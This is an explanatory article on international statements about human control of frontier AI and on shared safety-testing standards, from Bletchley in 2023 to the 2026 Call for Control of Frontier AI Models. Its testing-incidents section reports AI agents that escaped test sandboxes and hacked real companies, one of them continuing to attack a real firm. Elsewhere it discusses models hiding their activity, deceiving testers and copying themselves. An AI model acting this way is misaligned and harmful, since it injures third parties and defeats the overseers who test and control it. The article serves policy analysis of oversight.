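# International statements on human control of AI and the prospects for common safety-testing standards

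## What human control and safety-testing standards mean

Twenty-two political leaders declared on 21 September 2026 that artificial intelligence "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a short statement launched by the President of Finland and the Prime Minister of Norway. Governments, scientists and AI companies have signed several similar joint texts since 2023. Many of these also demand that developers test their most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, for danger before releasing them, using a shared standard. The Call and the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which followed on 9 November 2026, are the most specific of these texts so far. The United States and China have signed neither.

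Few, if any, governments appear to object to the sentence about human control of AI, partly because it leaves open who should control what.

### Three meanings of control

Engineers usually take human control to mean that the people who run a system can steer it, correct it and switch it off, which can be called operator control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, described the opposite condition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The word "reliably" matters because an operator who managed to stop a system once may have been lucky.

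Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, write that scholars and policymakers often conflate oversight with control. They reserve "control" for what people do before or during a system's operation. Someone who reads the logs a week later and finds that an agent misbehaved has exercised a kind of oversight, but not control, because the agent had already acted.

In military diplomacy, human control instead means that a person must decide before anyone uses force. An off switch does not meet this requirement, because if a drone selects and strikes a target while its crew could have called it back at any moment, the crew had operator control but no person decided on the strike. The military and non-military discussions also take place in separate forums, since the UN panel's remit covers only the non-military domain.

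The last sense of control is power over companies. Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre had this sense in mind a few days before he launched the Call. In *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), a report by the Norwegian news agency NTB, he said the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, used the same idea to criticize the Call, arguing in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians are losing control of the firms rather than of the technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the European Union and the United States could enforce existing law against the developers now.

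Spielkamp has a point about delay, but a regulator needs to understand the systems it oversees as well as have legal power over them. Most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026, as summarised in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*.

A signatory can easily meet one of these senses and miss another. For example, a country's army might let no weapon fire without an officer's approval, while a company there trains AI agents whose misbehaviour its staff notice too late to stop, and no ministry has the right to inspect the company's tests or to halt them. People in that country decide on the use of force, but operator control has failed and there is no public authority over the company. The government could still honestly sign the sentence in the Call. In statements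 about frontier models, the signatories are mostly talking about operator control, and they disagree mainly about how much public authority is needed to secure it.

### How a safety test works

Testing is the main way to find out whether a model is dangerous before the public can use it. Testers first choose a danger, such as a model breaking into computer networks. They cannot test this on a real bank, so they set a substitute task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a common task of this kind called a "capture the flag" challenge, which appears in the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic gave its models a fictional scenario and told them that a secret piece of information, the flag, was on another machine on the network. The models had to break in and retrieve it.

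Next, the testers write the model's instructions, give it tools such as a command line, and set a limit on time, steps or computing power. Together with the software that runs the test, these make up the test harness, and the same model can score differently with a different harness. This setup matters more now that developers are building agents. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (UN News, 2026) distinguishes agents, which perform tasks independently on a user's behalf, from chatbots, which respond to prompts. A list of questions may be enough to test a chatbot, but to test an agent, the testers have to build a small simulated environment for it to act in.

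The same model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the task and score all the runs. They compare the result with a threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance at which extra safeguards are supposed to begin. Then someone has to decide whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, strengthen the safeguards and test again, or hold it back. In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed a model named GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

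Success in such a test is stronger evidence than failure. A model that captures the flag can do at least that much, but one that misses it may lack the skill or may have had poor tools and too little time. Nobody knows exactly how well a fictional network represents a real power grid. Two competent teams could also choose different tasks, harnesses, scoring methods or thresholds and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A common standard could narrow those differences. It would help less with deciding how much risk to accept, which is a political question even when everyone agrees on the score.

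### Who runs the tests, and with what access

The developer can run any test it likes. It has the model, the earlier versions and the training records, and it can switch off the safeguards. Testing without safeguards matters because a model's refusal of a dangerous request shows only that its safeguards worked that time. The developer also has a financial interest in the results.

That is the case for independent evaluation, in which a qualified outsider does the testing. A hired evaluator needs the model before its release, a version with lowered safeguards, enough runs to get a stable score, and the records of what the model did. Its contract determines how much of this it gets, and it may want the developer to hire it again. A government institute needs the same access but does not depend on the developer's fees. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the summer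 of 2026. But unless a law gives such an institute a right to this access, it too depends on the company's willingness to grant it.

In the Call, the leaders ask companies to grant evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks" but do not say how much is sufficient. The UN panel found in July that safety tools often rely on the limited testing data that companies choose to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. In November, the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers concluded in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that Europe must build its own capacity to evaluate AI, independently of the companies that develop it.

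### The testing incidents of 2026

By any of the definitions above, operator control failed during an OpenAI test in July 2026. OpenAI had reduced its models' guardrails for the test and was running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected it only after it had ended and the FBI knew of it, according to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). The agents also compromised a customer of a second technology company, Modal Labs.

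Other developers then checked their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations, in one case as early as April. Two of the three had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Meta disclosed a similar breach of another company on 5 August. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that configuration errors had left the test environments at Anthropic and Meta open to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agent found its own way out. Using an outside tester did not prevent the Meta and Google breaches, which occurred during evaluations run by Irregular, an independent testing firm.

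Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that he thought many in his field would see Anthropic's error as "sloppy" (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also sees neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson of the OpenAI case, but it worries more that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety rules they have understood, and hide what they do. These concerns call for different standards. Good sandbox rules would fix most of the problem if it is sloppiness, but they would not make test scores reliable if agents can learn to hide their activity.

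Martin's explanation fits the Anthropic and Meta cases fairly well, though the models' own behaviour also made some difference. One of Anthropic's models stopped once it had identified its target as real, while another kept attacking a real company as though it were the fictional one. The OpenAI case is harder to explain by carelessness alone. The number of known incidents is also a poor guide to how many have occurred. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic found its hacks because it had started looking.

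### From declaration to law

Whether a company must test and keep its tests contained depends on the kind of text the rule appears in. Politicians use the word "standard" for anything from a shared aspiration to a numbered technical document.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | Who checks it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Governments, sometimes with scientists | Nobody in particular; journalists and other signatories may ask | Embarrassment |
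| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at a government's urging | The company, or an auditor it accepts | Bad press, and possibly a claim that the company misled the public |
| Best practice | Practitioners, institutes, trade groups | Nobody, unless a customer insists | Nothing directly |
| Technical standard | Expert committees of a standards body | Auditors and certifiers | Loss of a certificate or a contract; legal penalties only if a law adopts the standard |
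| Law | A legislature | Regulators and courts | Fines, court orders, damages |

The Call is a non-binding declaration that sets no technical thresholds and creates no testing regime, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders ask in it for "mandatory" testing, but that request has no force until a legislature acts on it. The verbs in such texts usually show how binding they are. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which followed a meeting on 12 November 2026, says that ministers "committed to explore" collaboration, including sharing best practices on testing between the two countries' AI bodies, and a government could hardly break such a commitment.

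Voluntary commitments are often more concrete, though outsiders may have trouble checking them. After the summer's incidents, the major American AI companies signed a White House agreement to develop AI responsibly, which NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes as nonbinding. US officials had also finished a voluntary framework for cybersecurity tests by early August. They discussed the rules with the companies but did not publish them, and they told developers that the framework would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

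Best practice tends to come from the people who do the work. After the Meta breach, Irregular said it was preparing a paper on how to contain cyber tests safely. Laboratories could adopt or ignore its advice. A standards body might later turn such advice into a technical standard, with fixed requirements for isolation, monitoring and record-keeping that an auditor could use to check a test site.

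A state can sue over AI safety testing under laws that were not written for AI. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents, relying on a general statute against unfair competition and the doctrine of public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests and misled the public about their safety, so a company's own assurances can be used as evidence against it. According to the state, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of these claims. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's response that the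 suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

California asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for OpenAI, though a court might count differently. The state also wants the company to hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it seeks injunctions, which could affect how OpenAI runs its tests. To grant one, a judge would probably have to decide what safeguards are adequate. Because there is no agreed technical standard, the parties would have to base their arguments on best practice and OpenAI's own promises.

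## Declarations by governments and scientists, 2023 to early 2026

At the first AI summit, in November 2023, governments said they would work towards shared standards for testing AI "in due course", but set no deadline. Three more summits have followed, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The number of countries supporting the main declaration rose from 28 at the first summit to 87 at the fourth, but by then the declaration no longer mentioned safety testing. Over the same period, scientists and public figures called for much stricter limits, which they have no power to impose.

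### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. All 28 countries represented there, including the United States and China, backed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as did the European Union. New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

The signatories treated human control as a problem to study. They warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system might do things nobody wanted. Three years later, the leaders behind the Call declared that AI must remain under human control, which the earlier signatories had not done.

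They gave developers the main responsibility for testing. Governments would develop their own testing tools and expertise, according to their national circumstances. A company could satisfy this text by testing its own model with its own methods and telling outsiders as much about the results as it thought the context required.

On 2 November, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta went further and agreed that new models need tests both before and after release. The UK government recorded the agreement in its statement as chair, *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments accepted an "increasing role" in making sure that someone outside the company evaluates the frontier models built in their country. They planned to share results with other countries where the model would be used, if they could do so safely, and to develop common methods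 and eventually common standards.

China was not in this group. The governments wrote that they would work with others that had "aligned interests", and they wanted the tests to cover threats to national security. The full results of a hacking test reveal what the model can attack, so the United States and its partners had an understandable reason not to share them with a rival. But China's absence meant that joint testing began without the country most likely to build frontier models outside the United States and its allies.

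### Seoul, May 2024

Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU met by video on 21 May 2024 and adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). In it they supported the creation of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, but mentioned neither testing nor human control. They gave more detail in an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the South Korean president's office. There they said that they might create evaluations and data sets together, that they intended to promote international standards, and that they hoped to form a network of institutes.

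The most useful Seoul text came the next day, when ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China, Brazil and Ireland had backed the Bletchley Declaration but were not among the 27. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it were able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by bypassing its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without explicit human approval.

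This was an advance on Bletchley's "issues of control", which nobody can measure. A tester can give a model the means to copy itself to another server and see whether it does so without permission. The ministers also recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of dangerous models, and planned to draw up testing guidelines through their institutes. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France, on the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without extra safeguards. Several AI companies promised at the Seoul summit to set such thresholds for themselves.

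### Paris, February 2025

The Paris summit produced no thresholds. Its main text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), mentions neither safety testing nor human control. On safety, the signatories commended the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and the risks AI poses to reliable information. They announced new projects, including a platform for public-interest AI and an observatory on AI's energy use. They also reaffirmed plans for a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which have since begun work.

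The French presidency's first-day list of signatories includes 57 states, among them China and India, along with international bodies, research institutes and one company, Hugging Face. (The list has 58 state entries because Estonia appears twice.) The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

The British government said it agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and a serious treatment of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), gave the same explanation five months later in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC that he found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. The prime minister's office denied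 that it was following the US government's lead.

The American government did not give its reasons. According to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*, there were reports before the text came out that US officials objected to the words "sustainable and inclusive AI". The best evidence of the government's reasons is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave in Paris, transcribed in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He did not oppose all international rules, since he asked for regimes that foster AI rather than strangle it.

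Britain and the United States seem to have had opposite reasons for not signing the statement, as the Law Gazette pointed out at the time. Britain said it did too little on security, while the US administration apparently thought the whole approach favoured regulation too much, so no redraft could have satisfied both governments if they meant what they said.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Both governments signed a year later. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), which India hosted, lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

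The declaration gained such a broad list of endorsers by leaving out safety testing, human control and human oversight. The word "safety" does not occur in it. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that is open to all and voluntary to use. Companies announced their own voluntary commitments, including one to gather evidence on how AI affects jobs and skills, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

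The American signature fits what Vance had said in Paris, since the declaration imposes no regulation. The British one is harder to explain. Britain said it refused the Paris statement because it was vague on global governance and weak on national security, but this declaration contains less on governance and nothing on national security. Ministers may have thought that being among 87 signatories mattered more than the quality of the text, or their explanation for the Paris refusal may have been incomplete. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times.

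The change of government in Washington is one reason testing lost its place, but probably not the only one. A promise to test frontier models mostly concerns the few countries where companies build them. A government without such companies gains little from it and may care more about getting computing power, skills and data. Before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. If those rankings are typical, each new signatory made it harder to agree on a strong paragraph about testing.

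The UN Secretary-General tried to combine the two agendas that month. UN News reports that he asked for more help for developing countries and for common approaches to testing and risk management, grounded in international law. He added that humans "must keep control over every life-and-death decision", referring to human control of military AI.

### Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists started signing joint texts with Chinese colleagues in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. That month, four researchers started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The two Chinese founders were Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. The other two were Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, also a Turing laureate, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The group has met five times.

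Their first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The participants asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability and independent audits of their developers. They also wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. These demands were already far stricter than what governments agreed at Bletchley.

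In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Their last red line was that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the others. This red line matters for testing because a model that can hide its abilities from its testers may pass the tests for all the others.

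The Venice meeting in September 2024 dealt with how governments could act on such limits. The signatories warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and called AI safety "a global public good", quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They asked states to agree in advance how they would respond to an AI emergency. They also proposed that developers whose models passed certain thresholds should have to make a convincing case that the models were safe before deploying them. Finally, they wanted independent research into verification, so that one country could check another's claims without relying on trust.

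The Shanghai statement of July 2025 deals most directly with human control. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, joined Yao and others there to discuss AI systems that deceive people. IDAIS summarises their aim as keeping advanced systems controllable and aligned with human intentions. They asked developers to provide evidence of safety, including outside evaluations, before deployment. They also asked governments to agree on verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, and researchers to work on systems that are safe by design.

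At their latest meeting, in London in 2026, the scientists put the misuse of AI first. They warned that attackers with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They asked states to recognise this as a common threat and commit to preventing it together, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Their priorities included stronger safeguards on frontier models and better evaluation. They listed loss of control among the broader challenges still ahead.

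Washington and Beijing probably find it easier to discuss shared enemies, such as criminals and terrorists, than the behaviour of their own laboratories. But giving priority to those enemies soon looked questionable, because within about two months of the meeting, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test without a criminal or terrorist directing them.

These statements show that experts from rival countries can agree on detailed limits. They are much weaker evidence of what the countries themselves would accept. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the first three statements, but he signed as a scientist and could not commit the Chinese government.

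In the more modest Singapore Consensus of 2025, researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, agreed on which safety problems most needed work. They sorted these into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. Because they did not ask governments to ban or require anything, governments with very different policies could support the work. The second edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has sections on assessing the risk of loss of control and on secure infrastructure for evaluations.

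### Calls for prohibitions and a slower pace

Other signatories wanted binding limits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), managed by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, came out at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reported that more than 200 prominent people had signed by then, and the number had passed 300 by mid-2026. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organisation.

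The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to ensure they were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They did not say what the lines should be. The organisers offer examples, such as bans on letting AI decide on a nuclear launch and on developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of them, but endorse none in particular. Leaving the lines unspecified made it easier for people who disagree about AI to sign, and it left diplomats to decide what the lines should be, which is the hardest part of the work.

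The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, followed in October 2025. Its signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. The statement did not specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or how a regulator would recognise a superintelligence in development, so a company could claim that its next model was not one.

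In July 2026 an assembly of Nobel laureates issued the Rome Declaration, which called for slowing both the AI race and the nuclear arms race, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Shortly afterwards, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. A slowdown would give testers time to catch up, which no threshold can do alone. But it is harder to verify than a limit on warheads, because inspectors can count warheads and there is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI development.

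### The Red Lines deadline

The call for red lines is the easiest of these to check, because its organisers set a date and described the steps that could lead to an agreement.

| Step the organisers proposed | Timing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing countries raise red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS | No date | Some progress: diplomats from over 20 countries have engaged with the campaign, and France made AI safety a priority of its G7 presidency |
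| The UN scientific panel publishes a brief on red lines | No date | Partly met at best: the panel published a paper on loss of control, one relevant risk |
| Governments endorse initial red lines at the India summit | February 2026 | Not met: the New Delhi declaration contains no prohibitions |
| The UN Global Dialogue produces a document with clear, verifiable red lines | July 2026 | The Dialogue took place, but no agreed list appears to have come out of it |
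| A UN resolution invites treaty negotiations, or willing states launch them | End of 2026 | No launch of negotiations appears to have followed; the Call and the Paris Declaration come closest |

With less than four weeks left, the main demand, an international agreement on red lines for AI with a way to enforce them, had not been met. The Call is not binding, and both it and the Paris Declaration lack American and Chinese signatures.

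Some of the organisers' examples have official support, but governments gave it before the campaign began. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and in 2021 all members of UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, opposed using AI for social scoring. The organisers' account of their progress is mostly about meetings. They held six workshops in five countries and found that the same six areas of risk came up each time, including loss of control and cyberattacks. They see this as a sign of convergence, and it may be, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are more likely than others to support red lines already.

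The organisers also argue that binding rules are possible because rival states have agreed on them before. Their best example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Limits on AI would be harder to verify than a chemical stockpile, which inspectors can weigh, because a model's measured ability depends partly on the test harness. Negotiating that treaty also took more than a decade, while the Red Lines signatories gave governments 15 months. The red lines are not a bad idea just because the signatories missed their target, which was never realistic and failed partly for that reason.

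### Whether the texts changed anything

This record gives critics of such declarations plenty of support. No government faced a penalty for falling short of the declared aims. The shared standards promised at Bletchley did not exist three years later. The ministers in Seoul hoped to have proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris signatories did not mention them.

The AI institutes are the best evidence for the opposite view. The UK announced its institute in the same statement that promised work on shared tests, and told it to prepare for the next generation of models. By the summer of 2026 that institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reports that South Korea's president announced plans for a Korean institute at the Seoul summit. The network that leaders at the summit said they wanted was formed later that year.

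China created its own counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions, and doubts how much Chinese leaders wanted to address catastrophic risks. The association is therefore limited evidence of Chinese safety policy, but it does suggest that the summits had an effect, because they gave China an international discussion to join.

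Some of this would have happened without the Bletchley summit, since the UK had set up a taskforce on frontier AI months earlier and its institute grew out of that. The summit gave the national project an international role and gave other governments a model to copy. An organisation with staff and a budget is also harder to abandon than a declaration. The American institute survived a change of president, though the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title.

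The scientists' influence is harder to trace. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 warned against AI that copies itself without explicit human approval, and the ministers in Seoul used almost the same words two months later. The ministers' advisers may have read the statement, or both groups may have drawn on the same research. Even if the scientists did supply the wording, only one of the two governments they most needed to persuade adopted it, because China did not sign the Seoul text.

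## The September 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched the Call at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly. They seem to have put it together quickly. In mid-September, NTB reported that Støre was in close contact with colleagues abroad about AI, a week after the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Støre said that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had agreed within ten minutes to join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which draws on interviews by *The Wall Street Journal*.

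The leaders make one demand of companies, one of governments and regional organisations, and one of UN member states. The Call is not binding, but its demands are specific enough that one can ask what each signatory would have to do at home to meet them.

### The signatories

Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed the call at its launch. It had 22 signatures because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other European countries were Norway, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The remaining countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

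Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day after the launch. Some newspapers reported 22 countries, apparently because they counted signatures. The total also depends on the date, because the Call stayed open for other leaders to endorse. By 24 September, some press counts included Austria and France.

The absences at launch matter more than the exact number of signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea had not signed, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*. Italy and Poland had not signed either. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, not for the EU's 27 member states, only eight of which signed separately.

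The Call was a step back in one respect, because only four of the ten countries that had agreed at Bletchley Park to work together on safety tests signed it at its launch (Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore). The other six included the United States and Britain, whose institutes have some of the most experience of testing frontier models. But Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan now supported a demand for mandatory testing, which no earlier declaration by governments had contained. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, described the aim as finding practical ways to "build common ground and bring more countries along", as quoted in The Independent Singapore's *Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations*.

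### Testing before release

The leaders ask companies to develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". The word "mandatory" is puzzling because a company cannot impose a legal duty on itself. It can require its own staff to test models, but it can also change that rule later. A legislature or regulator would have to make testing a legal requirement, and the leaders do not say which one should. Their demand to governments covers standards, incident reports and expertise, but not legislation. A developer could therefore claim to have done everything the leaders asked even if no law required it to test anything.

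The call also does not specify which models count as frontier models, what they should be tested for, or what should happen to a model that fails. "Transparent" might mean that a company publishes its protocols, or only that it shows them to a regulator. "Pre-deployment" is also ambiguous, because a company may use a new model internally for months before it sells access, and a test just before the public release would come too late to prevent any harm in that time.

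To meet this demand, a government would need a law specifying which models it covers, which authority is in charge, who is qualified to evaluate a model, what evaluators have a right to see, and what the penalty is for noncompliance. Most signatories have no leading frontier developer on their territory, so their laws would have to apply to foreign companies that offer models there. The obvious sanction would be to keep an untested model off the market. If Iceland did this alone, Icelanders would lose access to the model, but the developer would lose few customers. The threat would be much more credible if the whole EU made it.

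On 12 October, three weeks after the launch, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reported that the Norwegian government was working on a new AI safety strategy.

In the incidents that prompted the Call, models broke into real companies during tests, so more testing would not have prevented the break-ins. The leaders evidently knew this, since they mention AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" in their opening paragraphs. But the Call does not ask for secure test sites, unless "safety protocols" is meant to cover them. A legislature that copied the demand word for word could require more of the dangerous tests without requiring anyone to contain them.

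### Standards, incident reports and expertise

The leaders ask governments and regional organisations to "further develop and coordinate common standards" but name no standards body and set no deadline. So a government whose officials already attend meetings about AI standards could say it complies.

Sharing reports of serious safety incidents is perhaps the easiest part of the Call to put into effect. But a government can share only the incidents it knows about, and Google, for example, confirmed its Gemini model's break-ins only when a newspaper asked. A signatory would first have to require companies to report such incidents to a national authority within a fixed time. It would then have to decide which other governments could see the reports and how to protect details of unpatched security holes.

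It would also need to define "serious", which the leaders do not do. If the test were damage, an agent that escaped from its sandbox and then stopped would not count, although regulators might learn more from that case than from a damaging but familiar kind of attack.

The leaders also want countries in all regions to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Before the UN dialogue in July, governments had ranked this kind of help first, so it probably made the Call more attractive to countries such as Kenya. Access could mean that a wealthy country sends Kenya its test results, or that it helps Kenya train and equip its own evaluators. Only the second would let Kenya check whether the results deserved its trust, but it would cost far more, and the Call contains no pledge of money. To support local evaluators, a rich signatory would have to budget for training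 and computing power, while a poorer one would have to find specialists and keep them from leaving for better-paid jobs at AI companies.

### An international institution

The leaders ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. This is the most ambitious goal in the call but the lightest duty, because a government can explore an idea by sending a diplomat to a meeting about it.

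Some press accounts made the proposal sound stronger than it is. cash.ch described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks. The version published by the President of Finland does not include the word "binding", and to "enable" verification might only mean developing methods for others to use. An NTB summary, reproduced in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), said the institution would summon states that overstep the limits. But the thresholds concern what AI can do, not how a state behaves, and the meeting would not be a hearing for states that had broken rules.

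Stubb went a little further than the text he had signed, which used the cautious word "explore". In a statement in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), he encouraged UN members to act so that such institutions would exist.

The Call does not specify where the thresholds should lie or who would decide that a model had crossed one. Experts could not easily settle these questions later. A company might report a score below the threshold while an outside evaluator, using a better test harness, found one above it. Someone would need the authority to resolve the dispute before any states could meet. The Call also does not specify what the states could do once they had met. They might agree on extra safeguards or ask for a delay, but the Call does not propose any power to block a release.

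If the institution were created, a state with frontier developers would have to let outsiders check those companies' claims. This serious obligation would fall mainly on the United States and China. Norway and Finland were asking for something that would place little burden on their own companies, and the US and Chinese governments were almost certain to notice.

Stubb and Støre have both compared the body they want to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports Støre's comparison. Stubb told POLITICO that he would personally prefer such an agency within the UN, but wanted to leave the form open so that nobody would reject it merely for being a UN body. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței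 artificiale „sub control uman”* interprets this remark as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the organisation.

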